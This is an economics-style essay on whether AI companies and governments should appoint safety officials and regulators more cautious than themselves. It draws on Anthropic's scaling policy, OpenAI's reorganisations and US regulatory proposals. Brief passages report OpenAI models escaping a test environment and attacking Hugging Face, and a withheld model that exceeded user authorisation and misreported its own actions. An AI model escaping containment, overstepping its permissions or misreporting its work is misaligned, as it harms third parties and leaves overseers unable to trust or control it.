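Leaders who do not expect anyone to react may still want a cautious official because they distrust their own later judgment. Suppose they give harm a weight of 1 today but expect to give it only ½ in the week of a launch. By today's standards, the best official is one who will still give it a weight of 1 that week. This official is more cautious than the leaders will be under pressure, but no more cautious than they are now. The choice follows the ally principle, applied to the leaders' present preferences.

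Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that his company would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This promise relies on a later judgment by him and his colleagues, made when they would have the most to lose from reaching that conclusion.

Harm to outsiders gives a stronger reason for caution, but an appointment made for that reason serves society rather than the company. Suppose that counting everyone's harm raises the proper weight from 1 to 3, and that society values the company's lead as highly as the company does. An official with a weight of 3 reduces society's loss from 2.00 to 1.50 but raises the company's from 1.00 to 1.25. A company that cares only about itself will not appoint this official. Leaders who care about outsiders will, but then the official shares their values and is more cautious than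 the shareholders, not the leaders. So someone other than the shareholders has to make or protect the appointment.

### Who can stop a model, and who can overrule them

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide together whether the company has assessed its risks adequately and whether training or release should go ahead. The officer also reviews major contracts and settles questions about what the policy means. But the officer is a member of staff, and the policy provides no fixed term, no protection from dismissal and no procedure for a disagreement with the chief executive. In October 2024 Anthropic appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, a choice closer to the ally principle than to Rogoff's advice.

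Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic designed it to eventually elect a majority of the board. The trustees have a direct say over a model only when the company justifies going ahead largely on the ground that other developers' models already create similar risks. Both the board and the Trust must then approve. Like Lohmann's override, this requirement makes a departure from caution harder without forbidding it. According to Anthropic's public log of changes to the policy (2026), the Trust gained the power in April to request an outside review of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

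The chief executive and the officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The trustees therefore cannot veto a weaker policy, but they can replace directors as seats come up. A reader commenting on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* argued that the board could dismiss the chief executive for the public's sake and win in court if it had weighed shareholders' interests by a reasonable process. The reader doubted that the Trust would be a meaningful check in practice.

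At OpenAI, the Head of Preparedness leads work on catastrophic risks. Under the company's April 2025 rules, an internal Safety Advisory Group made recommendations, and the chief executive or somebody he designated decided. The board's Safety and Security Committee could review that decision, and the board could reverse it. In the terms of the previous section, the Head of Preparedness was an adviser who had to persuade. Google DeepMind's 2025 rules left approval to internal councils, such as its AGI Safety Council. A council is harder to dismiss than one person, but its members can outvote or replace a cautious colleague without anybody outside noticing.

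### What happened to Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Under the 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, if the safeguards were late, the company would also act promptly to reduce the risk to acceptable levels in the meantime. Anthropic replaced the commitment on 24 February 2026. It now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

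Anthropic still makes two narrower promises to delay. If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model can already make that case, Anthropic will delay until it can too. Neither promise covers the most likely situation, in which a careless competitor is close behind.

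This looks like time inconsistency. Anthropic made the promise when keeping it required little sacrifice and withdrew it when its leaders thought it reasonably likely that the next thresholds would arrive within two years. Karnofsky disagrees, arguing that a unilateral promise to pause was never a good idea and that the company was correcting a design fault. He has an obvious interest in defending the decision, but his account of what went wrong is specific.

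In 2023 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, worked with Karnofsky on an outline for AI developers' safety policies. The outline had an escape clause that let a developer continue if rivals' progress was unacceptably dangerous and it had exhausted other remedies, provided it openly told its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Karnofsky now thinks this overestimated how clear the danger would be. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger protections because it could no longer show that one risk was low. More than nine months later, even after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thinks a company that invoked the clause in those conditions would seem to be raising a false alarm.

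Karnofsky also describes a problem that Rogoff's model leaves out. An AI company measures the danger of its own models, whereas the central bank does not compile the inflation figures. Under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds would have forced a pause or slowdown. He felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, although he does not think the company's judgments were unreasonable. A stricter official would raise the stakes of each finding and so increase the pressure on whoever makes it.

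Events in November are consistent with this. One of Anthropic's thresholds is a doubling of the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to AI doing the research. On 10 November, ahead of its stock-market listing, the company told American regulators that it had met this threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the company based the finding on what it expected of future models. Zinner also notes that a day earlier it had judged its newest released model to be below the threshold, while calling that assessment uncertain. The finding no longer forces a pause, which may have made it easier to reach. The facts may also have changed, or the company's lawyers may have wanted the risk in the prospectus.

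Karnofsky began pushing for Anthropic to drop the promise in February 2025, and the change took a year of effort, so the commitment was at least somewhat hard to break. Any punishment afterwards is harder to see. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a critic's list of the company's retreats that includes the dropped promise. But the people who cared most about the promise could not do the company much harm, and Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* (2026) reported in November that the company's stock market listing might break the technology industry's records.

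Anthropic then slowed down without having promised to. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company moved the start of its next model's pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. It also transferred more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei said that no incident prompted the decision. He called a six-week delay substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. According to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA*, the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. This is evidence that leaders can restrain themselves for at least six weeks, although the person who announced the delay can also end it.

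### OpenAI's safety posts in 2026

In February OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as Head of Preparedness. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called him "by far the best candidate", and that Scandinaro wrote about risks of extreme and even irrecoverable harm. Of the year's appointments, this one looked most like Rogoff's advice, since Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly because they thought it was not careful enough. Altman could observe the kind of background that Rogoff thought would identify a conservative.

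In July, OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, told staff that he was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over in the interim. Scandinaro's post still existed then.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report in August that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. An OpenAI spokesperson denied this, saying that the team still existed and that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. Both sides agree that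 senior staff within existing teams are now responsible for separate risks. The spokesperson's statement, as Constantin quotes it, does not mention Scandinaro.

In September OpenAI withheld a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model ["didn't quite meet the bar"](CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026)).

The faults concerned whether it stayed within what a user had authorised and accurately reported what it had done. Three scientists quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* welcomed the decision. Fazl Barez of Oxford added that outsiders need a way to find out how the company reached its decision, and that such choices should not depend on a voluntary process. OpenAI has not shown whether a safety official insisted, whether the leaders agreed from the start, or whether the July attack had made another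 incident too damaging to risk. The decision is therefore weak evidence on whether a stricter official would have made a difference.

### A like-minded official inside the research team

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, defended the July changes by arguing that safety work should be ["integrated with frontier-model development"](#) and have an earlier, more direct role in decisions about models and launches.

 

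Suppose a flaw costs 1 to fix while researchers are designing a model and 6 after training. Releasing the model with the flaw would do harm of 10, of which the company would bear 4. An official who shares the leaders' priorities, works alongside the researchers and spots the flaw early will get it fixed, since 1 is less than 4. An outsider who sees only the finished model can at best force the repair that costs 6.

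If the flaw shows up only after training, the ranking reverses. The like-minded official releases the model, because 4 is less than 6, while an official who counts the whole harm insists on the repair. A company could split the two jobs, with like-minded safety researchers throughout development and somebody stricter deciding on release. In July, OpenAI put research and safety under one executive, who has to trade one against the other much as the company's leaders would.

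### The argument from profit

Some critics think the choice of official hardly matters. They argue that only large technology companies and profit-seeking investors will pay what it costs to train the most capable models, and that these funders would rather back a rival than a company whose safety official might refuse to release what they paid for. Leaders who let an official block profitable models will therefore run short of money and computing power, or lose their jobs. On this view, a strict official will keep the job only until there is something important to refuse, and leaders will drop a written safety policy when it becomes inconvenient.

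OpenAI's board had full legal authority to dismiss Altman in November 2023, but it could not make the decision hold. He was back within days, after most of the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft, the company's main investor. Even Karnofsky, who works for a developer, does not believe that any leading AI company will slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like Anthropic's.

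The argument is less convincing if it claims that companies never give up profit for safety. Mowshowitz reports Amodei's list of costly choices by Anthropic, including delaying a model called Mythos, filtering requests about biology very strictly and refusing to sell to Chinese companies. Mowshowitz accepts that these were expensive, though he thinks other considerations forced several of them. Caution can also help a company recruit. Amodei says that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he says, those companies take more interest in the practice.

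Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra is a weak test of the argument, because a model that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product. A better test would be a reliable, popular model that made it easier for a few users to hurt people who were not customers. The company's interests and the public's would diverge most in that case, and an official only as cautious as the company's commercial interest required would approve the release.

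Even if the argument is mostly right, it implies that the cost of overriding the official should be small, but not necessarily zero. In Lohmann's model, the first small increase in that cost above zero does the most good.

### Making an override visible and expensive

People can punish an override only if they know about it, and several of Anthropic's existing practices would help them notice one. The company publishes every version of its policy with a list of changes. It shares complete risk reports with at least 200 employees and has committed not to impose contracts that would stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. It also commissions a yearly outside check on whether it followed its own procedures. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the risk reports let the company signal that it considers the industry's risks unacceptably high even if it decides to proceed.

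These measures do not cover the most important case here, when the chief executive goes ahead against the officer's advice or replaces the officer. The company could address this by requiring the Trust's consent for either step and disclosing the step publicly within a few days. A fixed term would also help, because the company would then have to explain a dismissal. Delay protected central bankers because people used the time to respond, and a month's notice before a release could give staff, trustees and officials the same chance.

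Outside review is difficult to arrange. Anthropic must obtain a review only if the Trust asks, or if it has a model above the research threshold and has removed important information from the public report. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and have 30 days to comment, so their comments may arrive after the decision. Karnofsky explains that suitable reviewers are scarce because many people with the right expertise have social or financial ties to Anthropic's staff. Anthropic has begun to let evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and they could notice an override as it happens.

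Now that Anthropic is a listed company, investors can also follow its safety findings through its filings. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that in early November the company admitted it had not always recognised faster progress promptly. Investors can sue over a misleading statement, which gives the company a reason to report honestly. They are less likely to punish it for releasing a model too soon, unless an accident follows, so employees and trustees are a better check on early releases than shareholders.

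The difficulty of overruling the official should also depend on why the safeguards are missing. In the earlier example, a strict official was worth having only if the chance that nobody could build the safeguards in time was below 40%. Suppose instead that the leaders could easily overrule the official, but only if independent experts agreed that the safeguards had been impossible. In those cases the company would release the model, at a loss of 6, instead of waiting, at a loss of 10. The expected loss would be 2 + 6p, where p is the chance that the safeguards were impossible, and the official would be worth having as long as p was below two thirds. The weak point of the scheme is that it requires experts who can tell an impossible task from one that nobody attempted.

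### How an over-cautious official can fail

An official who refuses too often gives others a reason to work around the post. Leaders can split its duties among other teams, or assessors can find that a model falls just short of the threshold that requires the official's approval. Work can also move to where the rules are looser. The critic whose list Mowshowitz reprints complains that Anthropic has written a second, weaker framework with no binding provisions on models it uses only internally. Those models may do much of the research on their successors, so even a strict official who controls only public releases could miss the greater danger.

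Karnofsky adds that staff who think a requirement is unreasonable will follow its wording but ignore its purpose, and that their resentment can spread to safety work in general. An overly cautious official handles shocks badly in the model, but in a company they may also lose authority over ordinary cases, so excess caution is probably more harmful than the formulas imply.

Excess caution can also leave useful safety work undone. Anthropic gives this as a reason for dropping its promise, since a developer that stops while others continue may lose the ability to study the most capable models. Karnofsky describes a smaller version of the same problem. He worries that the old policy's focus on preventing the theft of model weights, the files that determine how a model behaves, led the company to neglect less glamorous security work. Mathur reports that in November Amodei said Anthropic had found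 and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei considered that number typical of what AI tools now find across the industry, so it does not prove that the old policy was to blame.

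## Should governments appoint AI regulators more cautious than themselves?

A company's safety official can stop only that company's models. A government can stop every model sold within its borders, and it has no shareholders waiting for a release. But it may promise to act if AI proves dangerous and then be tempted not to, because by then the companies may be large political donors, voters may use their products every day, and a foreign rival may be catching up.

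### A promise that gets harder to keep

Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, asks whether policymakers will still have the power to regulate AI once they know what harm it does. A government can impose the right rules on an established technology before the industry becomes politically strong. But it doesn't yet know the right rules for AI, and it learns them mostly by watching people use the products. Meanwhile, the industry gains influence as it grows.

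In Callander's account, that influence depends on how many votes the industry and its suppliers can deliver, where those voters live, how much money the industry has, and how much the public likes it. He cites as a warning the crypto industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 American elections. AI companies have money too. Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). But AI companies have less public sympathy. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) reported in October that voters were pressing lawmakers to slow AI down.

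A small example shows how much a cautious regulator could help. Suppose that acting against a dangerous product would lose the government 1 unit of political support today, that this loss doubles every year as the industry grows, and that the government considers the harm as bad as losing 5 units. It will act only if evidence of the harm arrives within 2.3 years. A regulator under the same pressure who gives the harm twice as much weight will act if the evidence arrives within 3.3 years, and one who gives it four times as much weight will act if it arrives within 4.3 years. Each doubling of caution adds one year. If the loss doubled only every two years, the government itself would act on evidence that arrived within 4.6 years.

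Slower growth helps only if evidence of danger arrives with time rather than with growth. If the danger becomes visible only when the industry has grown eightfold, removing the product carries a political penalty of 8 however long the growth took, so the government lets it stay. The regulator who counts the harm as 10 removes it. A regulator no more cautious than the government would also remove it if free of political pressure, because the penalty in this example is entirely political.

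Some of the harm from withdrawing a model will be real, however, because patients and customers suffer when hospitals and banks lose a model they depend on. A government with stable aims may then prefer to leave the model in place, like the government with houses on its flood plain, and developers who foresee this have less reason to build it carefully. Protection from lobbyists does not solve this problem, because the regulator must care more than the government does about the harm the model causes, and developers must believe that the regulator will still be there.

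### Who appoints and removes American regulators

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the US Commerce Department, tests advanced models. In April 2026 the administration hired Collin Burns to run it and removed him within days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House had realised he once worked for Anthropic. The company was then in a dispute with the administration, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Rogoff thought that a candidate's career would help a government find a conservative, but Burns lost the job because of his career. The reports mention the dispute with Anthropic, not his views on risk, so the case is better evidence that the director has no protection from dismissal than that the administration objects to caution.

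Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. An official said everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). Arvind Raman, who heads the centre's parent institute, took over as acting director.

The administration has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, using the president's preferred term for AI, and brought its staff closer to the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report in October that three senior officials would answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. By 8 November the centre still had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its findings on how safely models behave, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its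 budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Some people think that working near the president could bring the centre more money and attention, but an audience can punish a government for ignoring the centre's warnings only if it hears them.

The government has shown that it can stop a model without a regulator. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and lifted the controls nearly three weeks later. OpenAI changed its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Claims Journal reported that both companies called these demands excessive, and contrasted them with President Trump's earlier executive order, which set out a voluntary review of new models, designed with the companies. The controls were severe, but officials imposed them without a settled procedure and removed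 them through informal talks. Rogoff's banker works by changing what people expect, but a developer planning next year's model can't predict much from controls imposed this way.

On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. Clayton chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, in Trump's first term, and has no background in technology. The other leaders are the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the government's personnel office. The leaders report to the president and his chief of staff. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists the vice president and the Treasury secretary as members. The Force coordinates and advises. Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence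 Force" to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that it has 120 days to assess the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend how the government should respond, so its report should be due around the start of February 2027.

Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high". According to WBOI's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026), he also rejected calls for a pause because other countries are continuing to develop the technology. His views match the president's, so the appointment follows the ally principle. The Justice Department's AI task force, announced on 5 November, also follows this principle. Its founding memorandum, quoted in Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), assigns it partly to advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation".

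### Protecting the regulator from the president

An obvious objection is that a government that wants fast AI development has no reason to appoint a cautious regulator. Rogoff's principal wants low inflation and knows it will be tempted to give it up. A president who thinks the main danger is losing to China doesn't see his own future choices as a temptation, and by his own standards Clayton is a sensible choice. Advocates of a cautious regulator have to persuade someone who already fears giving in, such as a Congress that expects later presidents to be under more pressure than it is.

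Congress would then have to protect the regulator. Callander suggests an independent agency because opponents would need a Senate supermajority to weaken it by law. That makes the agency hard to abolish, but it does not protect its head. Since the Supreme Court's ruling on the Federal Trade Commission in June, the president can dismiss the heads of most independent agencies, and the Court's exception for the Federal Reserve rests on a history that an AI agency would not have.

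The European Union's arrangement is harder for one politician to undo. The European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and no single national government can dismiss a commissioner.

Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, proposes a way around the American ruling. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for brokers under the SEC's supervision. Its rules have the force of law for its members, but the president cannot dismiss its governors because they are not government officials. In Thomas's version for AI, only the board could remove its own members, who would serve staggered terms of more than four years.

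The idea had powerful supporters in July. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that the industry would pay for and the government would oversee, with independent technical experts reviewing models. The heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and SpaceX praised it. The Treasury secretary helped develop a similar plan for a regulator reporting to the SEC. The president's chief of staff was reviewing that plan, but Trump had not yet seen it. In September Trump instead asked the companies to police themselves under a voluntary accord, and his administration has not said how it will check that they do.

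| Body | Who chooses its leaders | Who pays | Who can remove them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department's testing centre | The administration | Federal budget | The administration |
| Super Intelligence Force | The president | Federal budget | The president |
| Treasury-backed regulator (proposed) | Unsettled in July | Unsettled in July | Unsettled, but the president can dismiss the SEC's leaders |
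| Thomas's self-regulator (proposed) | Industry and independent governors, subject to a government veto | A levy on providers of computing power | Only its own board |

Thomas's board would still answer to a government supervisor, whose head the president could dismiss. The board would need the supervisor's approval for its budget and every rule, and the supervisor could veto new governors. Thomas would limit the subjects on which the supervisor could rewrite rules, require it to give reasons and let the courts review disputes. These conditions would make an override slow and public, and delay and publicity were most of what protected Lisa Cook at the Federal Reserve.

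In late November, Trump announced that the SEC's chairman would soon make companies use the term "super intelligence", according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026). This is a small sign of how closely a supervisor may follow the president, though the SEC gave no details and the matter is trivial compared with blocking a model.

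### When the regulated pay

Critics of self-regulation fear that the industry would capture a body it pays for. Steele's *Financial Crises Teach Us* (2026) argues from the history of financial regulation that such bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. Thomas addresses the concern about funding with the levy on computing power. Providers would pass the cost on to all their customers, so no single developer could threaten to withhold the money, and the law would set a minimum and a maximum for the levy.

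How votes are divided on the board matters as much as the board's income. FINRA has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. If the industry governors on such a board vote together, a strict rule needs the support of all 12 public governors, because one defection would produce a tie. Thomas wants independent governors to outnumber the industry's by two or three. With 12 against 9, a strict rule would still pass after one defection but not after two. He also expects the industry's votes to split, because each rule burdens some firms more than others and firms want their rivals examined.

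His method of choosing independent governors would make it hard to appoint a conservative. A candidate would need majority support from both the industry's governors and the sitting independent ones, so that the industry respects whoever is chosen. The industry could therefore block anyone much more cautious than itself. The president could not dismiss these governors, but they would probably be no more cautious than the government.

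Thomas also sees that a self-regulator's easiest course is to write one set of rules that satisfies the law and then stop. To prevent this, he relies on the threat that the supervisor could request a rule by a deadline and impose its own if the response was inadequate. This uses Lohmann's override to push a delegate towards caution. The threat works only if the supervisor would carry it out, and under a president who wants speed the self-regulator could safely ignore it.

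Public regulators can be captured too. Callander warns that companies will look for the friendliest agency if several have overlapping powers, and advises Congress to choose one in advance. He also expects the first successful companies to lobby for standards that suit their own technical approach, which would push later companies to copy it. For the same reason, Thomas would not let the self-regulator decide which companies count as members.

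Another of Callander's remedies is to divide the industry instead of changing the regulator, so that the firms with the most money are not also the ones with many jobs and a popular message. Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework of 1 October would similarly let a company own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both, although she presents it as a competition measure. The framework is not yet a bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). It would also create a public authority funded by fees from the companies it licenses. If only approved companies paid, the authority would lose income whenever it refused one, so public ownership alone does not remove the conflict of interest.

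### Who has to prove the danger

Other critics fear a regulator that refuses by default. David Sacks, Trump's first AI adviser, blamed the progress of Chinese models partly on Americans pushing for new models to need government approval. A regulator takes the blame when a model it approved causes a disaster, but few people notice the benefits lost when it refuses one. An official who loses nothing by refusing has little reason to investigate, like the bridge inspector who barely minded closing a sound bridge.

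The law can make a regulator's character almost irrelevant by setting who bears the burden of proof. Under Jayapal's framework, companies would have to show in government testing facilities that a high-risk system was safe before releasing it. A draft bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress puts the burden on the government. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Commerce Department could act, and only by asking a federal judge to halt the model. The department would have to show that a disaster was foreseeable and close at hand, with losses above $1 billion or more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. Only biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape their developers' control would count as causes.

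Suppose tests can prove that 25% of new models are safe and 5% are dangerous, but are inconclusive about the other 70%. A law that requires companies to prove safety would block 75% of models, while one that requires the government to prove danger would block 5%. Under either law, a cautious official would block the same models as a relaxed one. The official's caution matters only if the law leaves the inconclusive 70% to the official's judgment. That share may be large in practice. Anthropic, for example, could not settle how risky one of its own models was.

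Mother Jones objects that the bill's threshold is very high and ignores harms such as fraud. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* adds that AI companies could pay the outside evaluators who look for the danger. The bill would also prevent the Commerce Department from restricting models without going to a judge, as it did with Anthropic's in June. That would protect developers from arbitrary decisions, but it would limit a cautious official as much as an erratic one. The bill is an early draft, and Congress is considering several others.

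### If other countries carry on

Clayton's case against a pause is a claim about how rivals would respond. A visibly cautious American regulator would slow both sides only if Chinese developers are racing mainly because they expect the Americans to race. Nobody has good evidence on whether that is their main reason, and officials who want speed have an interest in believing it is not.

The rules can change the response to a strict regulator. Thomas would apply American rules to foreign models sold in the United States, so that strict regulation would not put American firms at a disadvantage at home. Cloud companies could offer a foreign model only if the self-regulator had certified it. For models with published weights, the supervisor would keep a register of versions that had passed. Thomas concedes that a determined individual could still access a banned model.

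Google's proposal goes further, and Thomas thinks it is the lasting solution. Each country would test its own firms' models, and other countries would accept the results. A government would then have a commercial reason to appoint a regulator whom foreigners trusted. Suppose a country loses 3 units of benefit when a strict regulator delays releases, but gains 5 from access to foreign markets. The government should appoint the strict regulator, but only if other countries would reject a lenient regulator's approvals. A country that badly wants a particular foreign model may accept such an approval anyway.

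### A limit the regulator will want to keep

A government could also look for a rule that it will not be tempted to break. Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) studies a firm that learns about a technology both by expanding it and by waiting. The firm cannot reverse an expansion. It bears less of the harm than society does, or gets an outsized share of the gains, and it may know more than the regulator. The regulator can tax, subsidise or forbid each step.

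They look for the rule that does best in the worst case, across everything the firm might know and a wide range of aims it might have. That rule is a cap on scale at each date, set at the level the regulator would choose if it ran the technology itself with the information it has by then. Below the cap, the firm chooses the scale itself. The cap rises if the news is good and stays where it is if the news is bad.

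For example, suppose a technology has a 60% chance of being beneficial. For each unit of scale, society gains 1 a year if the technology is beneficial and loses 2 a year if it isn't. The firm receives the same gain but bears only a quarter of the harm. The scale can be 0, 1 or 2 and can't be reduced later, and one year of use reveals whether the technology is beneficial. Over two years, ignoring discounting, the firm would go straight to 2, and society's expected loss would be 0.8. With a cap of 1 in the first year, rising to 2 only if the technology proves beneficial, society's expected gain is 0.2.

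The regulator has no reason to depart from the planned cap, which it will want to raise after good news and hold after bad news. It would, however, break a promise never to go beyond 1 if the news were good. The cap also lets the firm act on what it knows. A firm with private evidence that the technology is harmful expects only losses, so it will stay at 0, which saves society a loss of 4.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, when there are finitely many possible scales, the adaptive cap is the only rule that is both best in the worst case and time-consistent. Other rules that do equally well in the worst case reward the firm for moving up towards the cap. A regulator would later want to withdraw the reward, because a firm that stops short may have learned something bad. Their definition of time consistency is fairly weak, requiring only that no other rule would do at least as well against every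 kind of firm and better against some. A regulator with a strong hunch about the firm it faces might still want to relax the cap.

In this model, society doesn't need a regulator more cautious than itself, because the cap never requires it to do something it will regret. But the model assumes that the regulator's aims never change, and Callander worries that they will. Suppose the first year's evidence is ambiguous. Society should allow expansion only if it is more than 67% sure that the technology is beneficial, while the firm wants to expand at 33%. If lobbying makes the regulator count only half of the harm, it will raise the cap at 50%. A regulator who starts with twice society's weight on the harm and gives up half of it under pressure will raise the cap at 67%, the same threshold as society's. If the pressure never comes, that regulator will wait until it is 80% sure.

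A speed limit therefore makes the regulator's character matter less, but someone must still be appointed. If the limit applied to computing power, an official of any temperament could check compliance. Thomas suggests 10²⁶ calculations in training as a first threshold for deciding which developers to regulate, but admits that this measures a model's scale, not its abilities. Deciding when the evidence justifies a higher limit takes judgment, and lobbying would be fiercest then. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the limits and how to enforce them. They also model a single firm and a single regulator, so their result does not answer Clayton's objection that other countries would carry on.
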